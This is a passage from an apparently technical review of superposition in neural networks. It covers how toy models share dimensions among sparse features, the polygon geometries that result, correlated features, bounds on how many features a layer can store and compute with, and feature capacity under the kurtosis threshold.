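This argument shows that some sharing helps, but not how much. In networks that Guo and colleagues trained on 10,000 equally important features, the effective number of features stored exceeded the width at every width they report. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner proved bounds on the gain for a variant that replaces the ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube. Linear solutions and solutions without sharing both reduce the loss by an amount of order p × m. With the cube and very rare features (p below about 1/m³), the best shared solution reduces it by an amount of order p × m³, provided there are at least m³ features to store. At width 10, that is like storing a thousand features instead of ten, up to constant factors. The cube helps because it shrinks small readings far more than large ones, so the many small overlaps nearly vanish. The proof does not cover the ReLU and assumes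 feature values that are symmetric around zero, but it shows that the advantage can grow much faster than the width.

### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

With more than two features, training also has to set the angles between their directions. When features are rare, two are seldom active together, so the best angles depend mainly on inputs with a single active feature. On these inputs, a negative reading along another feature's direction becomes zero, which is the correct answer, so only positive overlaps raise the loss. Elhage and colleagues compare this to the Thomson problem in chemistry, the problem of finding how mutually repelling charges arrange themselves on a sphere.

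Three features in a plane can avoid positive overlaps by pointing 120° apart. Any two directions then have a dot product of −0.5, and the network reconstructs a single active feature exactly. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses colours to illustrate the limits of this arrangement. If the three directions stand for red, green and blue, a dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0) has the same hidden vector as a salmon pink with values (1, 2/3, 2/3). When at most two of the three are active, no two colours share a hidden vector, but the toy model's simple readout still makes errors. For example, when red and green are both 1, it returns 0.5 for each.

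Instead of using a triangle, the network could fit three features into two dimensions by storing two as opposites and giving the third a dimension of its own. For rare features with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, this arrangement has a loss of about p²/3. The triangle has a loss of about 3p²/8, since each of its three pairs adds 1/8 on average when both members are active. The triangle's loss is slightly higher by these estimates, although Elhage and colleagues call it optimal for three equal features. Such a small difference suggests that details of the set-up can decide which shape appears.

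Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have positive overlaps. A bias of −0.31 would remove the false readings on neighbouring features, but it would also lower the correct readings. Longer weights can partly compensate. If the squared length of each direction rises to 1.45 and the bias to −0.45, a feature active at 1 comes out as 1 again, but one active at 0.5 comes out as only 0.28. Graded features therefore require a compromise, while features that are only on or off don't, since the network needs to get just one value right.

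Chen and colleagues calculated the loss exactly for two hidden dimensions and inputs with exactly one active feature. They proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points, where the gradient vanishes. With six features, outputting the average for each dropped feature, the costs are:

| Arrangement of six features in two dimensions | Features stored | Loss |
|---|---|---|
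| Two at right angles | 2 | 0.194 |
| Two opposed pairs | 4 | 0.097 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 0.062 |
| Hexagon | 6 | 0.048 |

The last two values are theirs, and the first two follow from the variance of the dropped features. Each extra feature lowers the loss by less than the one before. In their experiments, stochastic gradient descent often stayed near one polygon for a while, then moved suddenly to another with lower loss, much like the plateaus and jumps seen in linear networks.

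Trained networks show the same progression as features become rarer. Elhage and colleagues trained a width-2 network on five features of different importance. When every feature was always active, the network placed the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At p = 0.2 it stored the four most important as two opposed pairs, and at p = 0.1 it stored all five as a pentagon. In wider networks, sharing started among the less important features and spread to the more important ones as p fell.

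To study the shapes when all features matter equally, they trained networks of width 30 on 400 identical features. Over a wide range of p, the features formed opposed pairs, so each used half a dimension. At other values of p, features clustered at other fractions: 2/3 of a dimension for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra (four features in three dimensions), 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for square antiprisms (eight features in three dimensions). The shapes lay in mutually perpendicular subspaces, so features interfered only within their own shape. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) found in 3,200 further runs that the features' fractions add up to roughly the network's full width.

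The shapes also depend on how frequent each individual feature is. In a pentagon of equally important features with p = 0.05, making one feature more frequent pushed the others away from it, and making it rarer let them move closer. When it became rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two opposed pairs and the network dropped the rare feature.

These geometries may not extend far beyond the toy model. Elhage and colleagues suspected from the start that they were partly an artefact of the set-up. Researchers at Redwood Research replicated the phase diagrams and found that they look quite different with other activation functions. Shi and colleagues report that in a related model with a quadratic objective, features form one large shared block in cases where the ReLU model forms small shapes. The comparison of order p with order p² is safer to generalise because it needs much weaker assumptions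 than any particular polygon does.

### A replication across sparsity levels

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) rebuilt the toy model from scratch and trained it with 20 hidden dimensions and 20, 40, 80 or 160 equally important features. For each number of features, Bal tested seven levels of sparsity and trained the model three times at each level.

Sharing has no benefit when there are 20 features for 20 dimensions, but some features seemed to share dimensions in the first runs. After 1,500 training steps, about 82% of features appeared to do so at p = 0.01, and about 8% at p = 0.05. After 8,000 steps, the sharing had disappeared and the loss was close to zero. Rare features appear in few training batches, so the network learned them slowly. In experiments with very sparse features, unfinished training can therefore look like superposition.

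When there were more features than dimensions, sharing dimensions became the norm as features became rarer. The table shows the fraction of features that Bal classified as having a dedicated dimension.

| p | 40 features | 80 features | 160 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 or less | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The top row can't be taken literally, since 40 features can't each have their own dimension when there are only 20. The problem is Bal's formula for a feature's share of a dimension. Elhage and colleagues divide the feature's squared length by the sum of squared projections of all features onto a unit vector in its direction. Bal doesn't scale that vector to length 1, so the result is 1 for every feature whenever WᵀW is an orthogonal projection, including in principal-component-type solutions where directions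 overlap. It is also close to 1 for some features whose weights have almost vanished. A value of 1.00 is better read as a sign that the network behaves like a linear one. On that interpretation, the table fits the two-feature calculation fairly well. The switch to sharing happens around p = 0.4 for 80 and 160 features and somewhere above 0.7 for 40, on either side of the 4/7 threshold.

The same formula affects the most extreme case, with 160 features and p = 0.01. Each feature's share came out at about 0.08, low enough to classify them all as dropped. But their average squared length was 1.40, so the network had stored every one, and Bal describes this as a third regime of "diffuse sharing". With the normalised formula, the share becomes about 0.11, close to the 0.125 that each would get if 160 features divided 20 dimensions equally. This looks like ordinary superposition with eight features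 per dimension, and the weights are probably long to compensate for a negative bias, as in the pentagon. The loss was 0.136. Keeping 20 features and dropping the other 140 would give a loss of 0.46, so sharing lowers the loss by about 70%.

### When features occur together

So far the features have been independent, but real features are correlated. A text that mentions a goalkeeper is more likely than usual to mention a penalty, and a word can't be both the first and the last in a long sentence. In the argument by Guo and colleagues, the loss from storing two features as opposites is proportional to the probability that both are active. That probability is p² for independent features, but it can be anything from zero to p for correlated ones.

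In the two-feature example, suppose that the features are equally important, that each is active 10% of the time, and that their values vary independently when both are active.

| How the two features occur | Chance that both are active | Cost of dropping one | Cost of storing opposites | Cost of merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0 | 0.031 | 0 | 0.033 |
| Independently | 0.01 | 0.031 | 0.003 | 0.031 |
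| Always together | 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.008 |

Mutually exclusive features can share a dimension without raising the loss, even if they are common. For features that always occur together, placing them in opposite directions is the worst of the three options, because they cancel each other every time. Merging them is the best, although it keeps only the sum of the two values and discards their difference. This is a different kind of compression from superposition, because inputs with the same sum become indistinguishable.

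Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in training. Features that occurred together ended up at right angles if the layer had room. With less room, they ended up close together, so their interference was positive. With still less, the network merged them into their principal component. Mutually exclusive features tended to overlap negatively. In one experiment, the team trained a width-2 network on three pairs of features, with the members of a pair always active together. When the features were rare, all six formed a hexagon with partners side by side. As the features became more frequent, partners moved together until each pair collapsed into one direction. A network can therefore mix principal component analysis and superposition, with correlation favouring the first and sparsity the second.

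Correlations also strongly influence which features overlap, making the arrangement more repeatable. For independent, identical features, any pairing is as good as any other, so each training run can end up with a different one. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) trained ten models for each kind of input and compared the angles between their class directions across runs. With six classes in two dimensions, the average correlation between runs was 0.18 for uncorrelated inputs, 0.47 when classes were correlated in pairs and 0.92 when the correlations spanned all the classes. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the values were 0.17, 0.25 and 0.80.

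### Interference that helps

Correlation can make interference useful. Suppose two features always have the same value v, and the network stores both along one direction with weights of 0.71. Reading either feature gives the correct value v, half from the feature itself and half from the other feature's interference. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) calls this constructive interference. It shows that when the data varies along no more than m directions, a linear network reconstructs any number of features exactly, with interference supplying the part of each feature that its own weight leaves out.

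To test this on realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues trained the toy model on text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out common function words, and treated each word as a feature that is 1 if the word appears in a passage and 0 otherwise. The true features are known, as in the artificial data, but they have the correlations of real language.

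When a passage contained only the word "Beatles", the network barely reconstructed the word. In real passages, the network's output explained more than half of the variance in whether "Beatles" appeared, because related words such as the band members' surnames raised the reading through constructive interference. In 81% of the test passages containing "Beatles", the reconstruction was better with the surrounding words than without them. The network still needed the ReLU and a negative bias to filter out harmful interference, keeping the output at zero when related words appeared without "Beatles".

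Related words formed clusters when the layer had only 200 dimensions for the 10,000 words. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions, but they returned when training included weight decay, because solutions that exploit correlations need smaller weights. The months formed a circle. January appears in the text more often with December and February than with August, so the first two principal components of the month words trace a circle in the data, and the network's directions reproduced it. "Christmas" lay near "December", and the presence of "December" in a passage raised the reading for "Christmas". If a passage named all twelve months, their contributions nearly cancelled. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, even though no month was at right angles to all the others.

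Width affected which kind of sharing appeared. In a smaller experiment with 12 artificial features correlated in a ring, networks with fewer than 6 dimensions reproduced the ring. From 6 to 10 dimensions, they switched to opposed pairs and relied on the ReLU, and with 12, each feature had its own dimension. In the text model, the directions for the months became nearly perpendicular at a smaller width than those for the Roman numerals, so different groups of features can be at different stages in the same layer. At 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could explain at least half the variance of the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear one.

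These results could explain the circles of months and weekdays in language models, but circles can also come from the calculation a network performs. A network trained on modular addition forms circles because it computes with sines and cosines, even though its inputs have no correlations of this kind. Prieto and colleagues found something similar in a network that learned the compass directions between pairs of US cities. Every pair of cities appeared equally often, yet a linear probe recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98, and plotting them gave a map. To distinguish the two origins, they suggest checking whether a shape matches how often the features occur together. The circle of months in their text model does match, which points to shared dimensions, while the map of cities doesn't and instead reflects two coordinates that the network uses in its calculation.

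## How many features can one layer hold and use?

A layer that stores rare features along overlapping directions can hold more of them than it has dimensions. How many more depends on how the next layer reads them and whether it only recovers their values or computes something new from them. In this section, compression means superposition, the first of the three senses.

### How closely directions must crowd together

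At most m directions in m dimensions can be perpendicular to one another. With n unit vectors and n larger than m, some must overlap. The Welch bound gives a minimum for the largest overlap, meaning the largest dot product between two of the vectors, ignoring its sign:

largest overlap ≥ √((n − m) / (m(n − 1))).

For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, this is 0.030. For a million features in the same 1,000 dimensions, it is only 0.0316, and it never exceeds 1/√m.

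Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give a short proof. The dot products form an n × n matrix. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so they sum to n, and its rank is at most m because the vectors have m dimensions. The squared entries must therefore sum to at least n²/m. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal and dividing by the number of remaining entries, n(n − 1), gives the square of the bound. This is a lower bound on the root-mean-square overlap, and the largest overlap must be at least as large as the root-mean-square. In the pentagon, the root-mean-square overlap is 0.61, exactly the bound, but directions 144° apart overlap by 0.81. The triangle's largest overlap equals the bound because all its pairs overlap equally, by 0.5.

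Random directions keep average interference almost as low as the best arrangement does. When Borobia and colleagues gave random directions the best possible linear reading vectors, the mean squared interference was at most 0.05% above the minimum. Low average interference in a trained network is therefore poor evidence that training found a clever arrangement.

If we tolerate somewhat larger overlaps, far more directions fit. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use a standard construction that randomly sets every coordinate of every direction to +1/√m or −1/√m, where m is the layer's width. Two such directions overlap by more than μ with probability at most 2exp(−mμ²/2), so about exp(mμ²/4) directions can coexist without any pair exceeding μ. Doubling the width squares this number, so for μ = 0.2 the construction guarantees about 22,000 directions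 at width 1,000 and about 485 million at width 2,000.

### Reading several features at once

These counts concern pairs of directions, but a hidden vector can be a sum of several, so small overlaps can add up. Suppose 30 features are active at strength 1, and each has an overlap of size 0.03 with the same inactive feature. If all the overlaps have the same sign, the false reading for the inactive feature is 0.9, nearly as strong as a real feature. If the signs are random, they mostly cancel, and a typical false reading is about √30 × 0.03, or 0.16. Sometimes different inputs produce the same hidden vector, and no reader can tell them apart. This happened with two colours in the triangle, even though its directions are as far apart as the plane allows.

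The gap between 0.9 and 0.16 accounts for much of the disagreement between published limits. Typical overlaps shrink like 1/√m as the layer's width m grows, so interference from k active features is about k/√m in the worst case and √(k/m) in a typical one. To keep interference below a tolerance ε, the width has to grow like k²/ε² in the worst case but only like k/ε² in a typical one.

Garg and colleagues proved that the width needed in the worst case can't be reduced much. They required a single linear map to read each feature to within ε for every combination of up to k active features. A width of order k² log n is enough, and a width of order (k²/log k) log(n/k) is necessary. The lower bound was harder to prove because a feature's reading vector need not point in the feature's own direction. They also constructed a layer whose features remain readable even though their directions nearly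 coincide, because each reading vector only has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions.

The proof shows that any layer that is too narrow fails for some combination of features. A matrix of low rank cannot be close to the identity, so every large group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then implies that at least 2k features interfere this strongly with the reading of one feature. At least k of them push the reading in the same direction, so activating those k together gives an error larger than ε.

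Adding a bias and a ReLU to the reading leaves the lower bound essentially unchanged. This is compatible with the toy model, where the ReLU made sharing worthwhile, because the toy model's loss is an average, to which rare bad combinations contribute little. Garg and colleagues require a guarantee that a single bad combination violates.

A reader that solves a new optimisation problem for each input can manage with much less width. *Compressive Sensing* (Chou, Maly and Rauhut, 2026) reviews the field that studies this approach, compressed sensing. In principle, a width of 2k is enough to determine k active features, provided that any 2k feature directions are linearly independent. But finding them can require an infeasible search, and small errors can ruin the answer. The usual method, basis pursuit, picks the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those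 that would produce the observed hidden vector. It needs a width of order k log(n/k), and no method can recover features stably with a width of lower order.

This guarantee also restricts the feature directions. The map from feature values to hidden vectors must nearly preserve the length of every sparse list of values, a condition called the restricted isometry property. Random directions satisfy it with high probability. As of August 2026, no known non-random construction achieved it at the optimal width.

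The table compares these limits for a million features, using natural logarithms and leaving out all constants.

| Reader and guarantee | Formula | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse optimisation, every combination | k ln(n/k) | 115 | 216 |
| One linear map, a typical combination | k ln n | 138 | 276 |
| One linear map, every combination: necessary | (k²/ln k) ln(n/k) | 500 | 1,445 |
| One linear map, every combination: sufficient | k² ln n | 1,382 | 5,526 |

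The entries omit constants that differ between rows and depend on the tolerance, so they are not actual widths. The growth from k = 10 to k = 20 is more informative. The required width roughly doubles in the first two rows and triples or quadruples in the last two.

The second row comes from Vompa (2026), *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, which fixes the set of active features first and then draws the directions at random. Without noise, a linear map reads every feature to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the width is at least (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ). The constants are known, so we can calculate that a million features, with ten active, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, require about 1,530 dimensions. The random construction by Garg and colleagues, which has to handle every combination of active features, needs about 25,800 for the same tolerance and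 failure probability.

Vompa argues, plausibly, that networks normally operate in the easier, typical-case regime, but the proof assumes that the directions are independent of which features occur together. Training violates this assumption when features are correlated, which can make the readings better or worse. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found a similar gap between typical and worst cases for on/off features read with a ReLU. With suitable directions, the ReLU can read about m/log n features that are active at random. For random Gaussian directions, their worst-case guarantee covers only about √(m/log n).

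Identifying which ten of a million features are active takes about 178 bits, which would fit into twelve 16-bit numbers, so storage space is not the obstacle. A layer could in principle store the features' addresses, as computer memory does. But as Vompa points out, a small error in an address would give an entirely different feature, and gradient descent would struggle to train such a code. Representing features as directions takes more width, but small errors in the hidden vector then cause only small errors in the readings.

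A single layer reads features with a linear map and a fixed nonlinearity, so the linear limits apply to it. Several layers could exceed those limits. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement an iterative sparse decoder. If trained models do this, they could store features too densely for a standard sparse autoencoder to find, because its encoder computes features in one step.

### Computing new features costs more

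Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, studied networks that have to compute new values, rather than only recover existing ones as in the cases so far. The inputs are on/off features, and the task specifies n′ pairs of them. For each pair, the network outputs the logical AND, which is 1 if both features are active and 0 otherwise.

A layer can store n′ answers in about log n′ dimensions if only a few of them are 1 at a time, but computing them takes at least order √(n′ log n′) neurons. This is because the same architecture has to handle any list of pairs, so its weights must specify which list it has. There are so many possible lists that specifying one takes order n′ log n′ bits. A fixed number of layers of width m has order m² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, m² must be at least of order n′ log n′. For a million outputs,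 ignoring constants, storing needs about 14 dimensions and computing about 3,700 neurons. The bound still holds if the network gets a fixed fraction of the relevant inputs wrong, provided the fraction is below one half.

The bound applies to an architecture that must be able to learn every list. A particular list can need a much smaller network, as *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) showed. The paper's network computes the AND of every possible pair of n features. It connects each neuron to a random subset of the features with weight 1 and gives it a bias of −1, so the neuron fires only when at least two features in its subset are active. The average output of the neurons connected to both A and B shows whether both features are active. If only A and B are active, the average is 1. If only A and C are active, the average is close to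 zero because few of these neurons also connect to C.

When each input feature has its own coordinate, the required width grows only as a power of log n. If the inputs are in superposition, the network first has to read them approximately, and the extra interference raises the width to about √n, ignoring logarithmic factors. (The paper's abstract gives the weaker figure of n^(2/3).) These results are for very large n. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features, the factor log⁸ n in the first case is already about 25 billion, which is less than the 500 billion pairs of features but far wider than any practical layer.

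Adler and Shavit's construction handles arbitrary lists with order √n′ log n′ neurons, close to their lower bound. For features that appear in few pairs, it assigns each output a random set of neurons. Each input of the pair, when active, adds 1 to every neuron in that set, and a bias of −1 followed by a ReLU leaves a signal only if both are active. The construction then averages over the set, writes the result back in compressed form and removes the remaining noise. The outputs are exact, so these blocks can be stacked without accumulating errors. But the construction assumes at most two active inputs, and extending it to k active inputs multiplies the width by a factor that grows exponentially with k.

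Hänni and colleagues tolerate small errors and keep them from building up by alternating computing layers with layers that clean up the representation. By their estimate, a network of width m can then imitate a many-layered Boolean circuit of width about m^1.5 on almost all sparse inputs. Shi and colleagues note that the supporting argument is still a proof sketch.

### Does training find such solutions?

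An explicit construction proves that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent may never reach them. Hänni and colleagues give some reason for optimism by showing that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes every pairwise AND linearly readable with a small error, before any training. Their result also means that finding an AND with a probe in a trained layer is weaker evidence that the network computes and uses it, because the probe might have found it in the untrained layer too. To show that the network does so, researchers have to change the feature and observe an effect later in the network.

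Small trained networks sometimes share neurons between computations. Elhage and colleagues trained one to output the absolute value of each input feature through a hidden layer smaller than the input. Computing each absolute value separately takes two ReLUs, one for each sign, but with sparse features the network shared neurons instead. One neuron excited the wrong output along with the right one, another suppressed the wrong output, and a final ReLU removed any remaining negative value. Shi and colleagues describe work by Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), who trained networks on pairwise ANDs and found weight patterns like those in the theoretical construction.

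A third example led to a dispute. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 hidden ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. An obvious solution is to compute 50 of them perfectly and ignore the rest. With feature values spread evenly between −1 and 1, an ignored feature has a mean squared error of 1/6 when it is active, so the average over all features is 1/12. The trained network had a lower error than this and responded to all 100 features about equally well. Braun and colleagues took this as a sign that it computed more ReLUs than it had neurons.

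*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) traced the advantage to a side effect of the architecture. The original network placed its features along random directions in 1,000 dimensions and added its input to its output through a residual connection. Because the directions were not quite perpendicular, each feature leaked slightly into the others. Training this network is mathematically equivalent to training a plain layer on the target ReLU(f) + Mf, where the matrix M contains the leakage. The network could therefore lower its loss by fitting the linear part, Mf, without computing any more ReLUs.

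When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer beat the obvious solution on sparse inputs. With a random M the advantage returned, and it grew with the size of M up to a point. When they continued training a network on clean targets after training it with leakage, its loss went straight back to that of the obvious solution. This suggests that the leakage had not simply helped training find a good solution that would work without it. The results are strong evidence against the original interpretation, although they could not fully explain how the network uses M.

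Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the leakage and changed the loss from the square of the error to its fourth power. (Heimersheim is an author of all three papers.) With squared error, the network again learned half the features and ignored the others. With the fourth power, it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was 28 times lower than that of the obvious solution. Every other exponent they tried above 2, the lowest being 2.5, also spread the error evenly.

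A linear network gains nothing from sharing dimensions between features under squared error, but it does gain under fourth-power error. Suppose 100 features share 50 dimensions evenly and one feature is active at strength 1. The best linear readout returns 0.5 for that feature, plus small errors on the other 99 outputs. If the network instead keeps 50 features and drops the other 50, the error is 0 when the active feature was kept and 1 when it was dropped. With fourth powers, the average loss is 0.5 for dropping half the features but only about 0.06 for sharing, because the many small errors nearly vanish.

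Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out how the new network operates. Each feature activates its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 combinations. When they moved the activity caused by one feature onto the neurons of another, the strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. Networks built from hand-designed combinations and three adjustable numbers came within about 12% of the trained network's loss. This is much stronger evidence for computation in superposition than a low loss alone, because the researchers identified a mechanism and tested it by intervention. The resemblance to the sparse random connections of Hänni and colleagues is only partial, because the trained network has one layer and computes graded values instead of ANDs.

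Borobia and colleagues saw the same contrast in 400 small networks of their own. They calculated a worst-case limit on how many features can be active at once if every feature is to remain readable by a linear rule. With squared error, even one active feature exceeded the limit. With fourth-power error, the limit rose from about 4.5 to 10.5 as width increased, but at the largest width it was only 1.18 times the limit for an untrained code.

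Squared error was enough to produce sharing in the toy model and in the absolute-value network, so the choice of loss can't be the whole explanation. Squared error was probably enough there because both networks end with a ReLU on every output, which can remove interference after the shared layer. The compressed-computation network has a linear output, so any interference from the hidden layer stays in the answer. A language model has further nonlinear layers after most of its hidden layers, and it trains on −log p instead of either power of the error, so neither version of the experiment shows which solution it would find.

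## How is limited width divided among features?

As training lowers the loss, it determines which features a network stores and how much of a layer each one uses, within the limits on how many features the layer can hold. Compression here again means superposition, which is usefully measured by the fraction of a dimension that each feature occupies.

### Feature capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call this fraction the feature's capacity. For a feature with direction wᵢ, it is

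Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature whose direction has length zero has a capacity of 0. Shi and colleagues point out that this is the same quantity as the share of a dimension that Elhage and colleagues measured in their toy models.

A direction of length 1 at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1. In an opposed pair, each direction has a dot product of −1 with its partner, so C = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a triangle, each direction has a dot product of −1/2 with two others, so C = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The capacities sum to 1 for the pair and 2 for the triangle, which is the number of dimensions each shape occupies. Features can also share capacity unequally. If one direction in an opposed pair is half as long as the other, the longer one has a capacity of 0.8 and the shorter one 0.2.

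For uncorrelated features with mean zero and equal variance, capacity is also the squared correlation between a feature's value and its reading along its own direction. Each feature in an opposed pair therefore has a squared correlation of 1/2 with f₁ − f₂, which limits how accurately a linear reading can recover it. A ReLU recovers rare features far more accurately than that, so capacity measures how much room a feature takes up but is a poor guide to how well the next layer can read it.

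### Why the capacities sum to at most the width

Scherlis and colleagues proved that the capacities of all features sum to at most m. *Spectral Superposition* describes feature geometry using eigenvalues, which also give a short explanation of this bound.

Let F = w₁w₁ᵀ + … + wₙwₙᵀ, an m × m matrix called the frame operator. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in the hidden space, and each eigenvalue λₑ is the total squared length that all the features together place along direction e. If a fraction qᵢₑ of feature i's squared length lies along that direction, the feature's share of the total there is |wᵢ|²qᵢₑ/λₑ. Adding up its shares over all directions gives the feature's leverage score:

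ℓᵢ = |wᵢ|² Σₑ qᵢₑ/λₑ.

Along each direction, the shares of all features sum to 1. The leverage scores therefore sum to the number of directions in use, which is at most m. In the same notation, capacity is

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σₑ qᵢₑλₑ.

The leverage score contains the average of 1/λ, while the capacity contains 1 divided by the average of λ. The first quantity is always at least as large as the second. For equally weighted eigenvalues of 1 and 4, for example, they are 0.625 and 0.4. No feature's capacity therefore exceeds its leverage score, so the capacities also sum to at most m.

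Scherlis and colleagues suggest the leverage score as an alternative definition of capacity. The two definitions differ in how the next layer reads a feature. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) interfere when the network reads each feature along its own direction, so their capacities are 0.74 each, a total of 1.47 out of a possible 2. Their leverage scores are both 1 because a different reading vector, such as (1, −0.75) for the first feature, removes the interference.

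A feature's capacity equals its leverage score only when the feature lies within a single eigenspace of F, the set of directions that share an eigenvalue. The capacities therefore sum to m, the network's full width, only if each feature meets this condition. Eigenspaces are perpendicular, so features in different ones don't interfere. *Spectral Superposition* illustrates this with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" form an opposed pair along the remaining axis. The eigenvalue λ of F is 3/2 in the plane and 2 along the axis. Each feature vector has length 1, so its capacity is 1/λ, which is 2/3 for the first three features and 1/2 for the other two.

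F stays the same if we relabel the features, whereas relabelling reorders the table of their dot products. Researchers can therefore use F to look for groups of interacting features without knowing in advance which features belong together. However, F alone cannot separate two groups with the same eigenvalue, such as two pairs of opposed features at right angles to each other.

### Where the next fraction of a dimension goes

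Scherlis and colleagues treat training as the problem of dividing a network's m dimensions among features so that the loss is as low as possible. Each feature i receives a capacity Cᵢ of between 0 and 1 dimensions. The marginal value of a feature is how much the loss falls per unit of extra capacity, −∂L/∂Cᵢ.

At the optimum, all partly represented features, meaning those with capacities strictly between 0 and 1, have the same marginal value. If one had a higher marginal value than another, moving a little capacity to it from the other would lower the loss. A feature gets a whole dimension if its marginal value is still above that common level when its capacity reaches 1, and gets no capacity if its marginal value is below that level even at a capacity of 0.

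The argument requires only that more capacity never raises the loss and that some arrangement of directions exists for every possible division of capacity. Scherlis and colleagues proved that, under their definition of capacity, such an arrangement exists for any capacities between 0 and 1 that sum to m.

Whether features share dimensions depends on how the marginal value of capacity changes as a feature gets more of it. With diminishing returns, the first part of a dimension is worth more to a feature than the last, so dividing the dimension among several features can be better than giving it all to one. With increasing returns, a dimension is worth most when a single feature has all of it, so features don't share.

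### The kurtosis threshold

Scherlis and colleagues studied when returns diminish by solving a model whose neurons square their inputs. The target is a single number, y = v₁f₁² + … + vₙfₙ², where the coefficient vᵢ determines how much feature i matters. The network computes the hidden vector h = Wf, which has fewer than n dimensions, and outputs |h|² plus a bias. Unlike the toy model, which reconstructs the features, this network has to compute something from them.

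The features are independent, each with mean zero, variance 1 and the same kurtosis K. Kurtosis is the average of f⁴ here, and it measures how much of the variation comes from rare, large values. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

Expanding |h|² gives a term |wᵢ|²fᵢ² for each feature and a term 2(wᵢ·wⱼ)fᵢfⱼ for each pair. The target contains no pair terms, so those are pure interference. With the best bias, the expected squared error is

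L = (K − 1) Σᵢ (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)².

The first sum measures how far each feature's strength is from its target, and the second measures interference. As features become rarer, K rises and interference matters less in comparison.

If each direction has its best length, the contribution of a feature with capacity C to this loss is

2(K − 1)v²(1 − C) / (2 + (K − 3)C).

This falls from (K − 1)v² when the network does not represent the feature to zero when the feature has its own dimension. The marginal value of capacity is (K − 1)²v²/2 at C = 0 and 2v² at C = 1, and these are equal when K = 3. If K is above 3, returns diminish and some features can share dimensions. If K is below 3, returns increase, so the m features with the largest coefficients each get their own dimension and the rest are not represented.

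Sparsity raises kurtosis, but the threshold for sharing also depends on the values a feature takes when it is active. If those values are spread evenly between −a and a, the kurtosis is 1.8/p, and sharing becomes possible below p = 0.6. If they are always −a or a, the kurtosis is 1/p, and the threshold drops to p = 1/3. If they are normally distributed, the kurtosis is 3/p, so any sparsity is enough.

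Above the threshold, features whose coefficients exceed a cutoff v\* each get a whole dimension, those with coefficients below 2v\*/(K − 1) get none, and those in between share dimensions. The capacities must sum to m, which determines v\*. The table applies this solution to six features in three dimensions, with active values spread evenly around zero.

| Coefficient v | Capacity at p = 1 | Capacity at p = 0.2 | Capacity at p = 0.05 |
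|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.7 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 1.4 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

At p = 0.2, keeping only the top three features would give a loss of 15.5, compared with 9.5 for the shared solution. At p = 0.05, more features share dimensions, including the least important one, but the most important feature still has its own dimension.

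Scherlis and colleagues also trained versions of this model with either ReLU or GeLU, a smooth variant of ReLU, and found the same overall pattern. At mild sparsity, a feature jumped from no capacity to a whole dimension as its importance grew, while at high sparsity it passed through a range of partial capacities.

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues, which reconstructs its inputs, fits the pattern less well. Over a large range of settings, a feature's capacity stays close to 1/2, probably because features form opposed pairs. With six features in three dimensions, even a feature that is orders of magnitude more important than the others can still share a dimension. In the squaring model, by contrast, a feature whose coefficient is 2.5 times that of the other five always has its own dimension, however rare the features are.

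Scherlis and colleagues trace part of this difference to geometry. If the capacities sum to the full width, the features must fall into groups that occupy perpendicular subspaces, with each group's directions spread evenly over its subspace. A single large group can divide its dimensions among its features in any proportion, but each feature's squared length must be proportional to its capacity. Using small groups restricts the possible capacities, because each group's total must be a whole number, but lets the network scale the lengths in each group separately. In the squaring model, the best lengths already satisfy the large group's constraint, so a single large group has no disadvantage. The reconstruction model seems to benefit from scaling the groups separately.

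### Why identical features split into two groups

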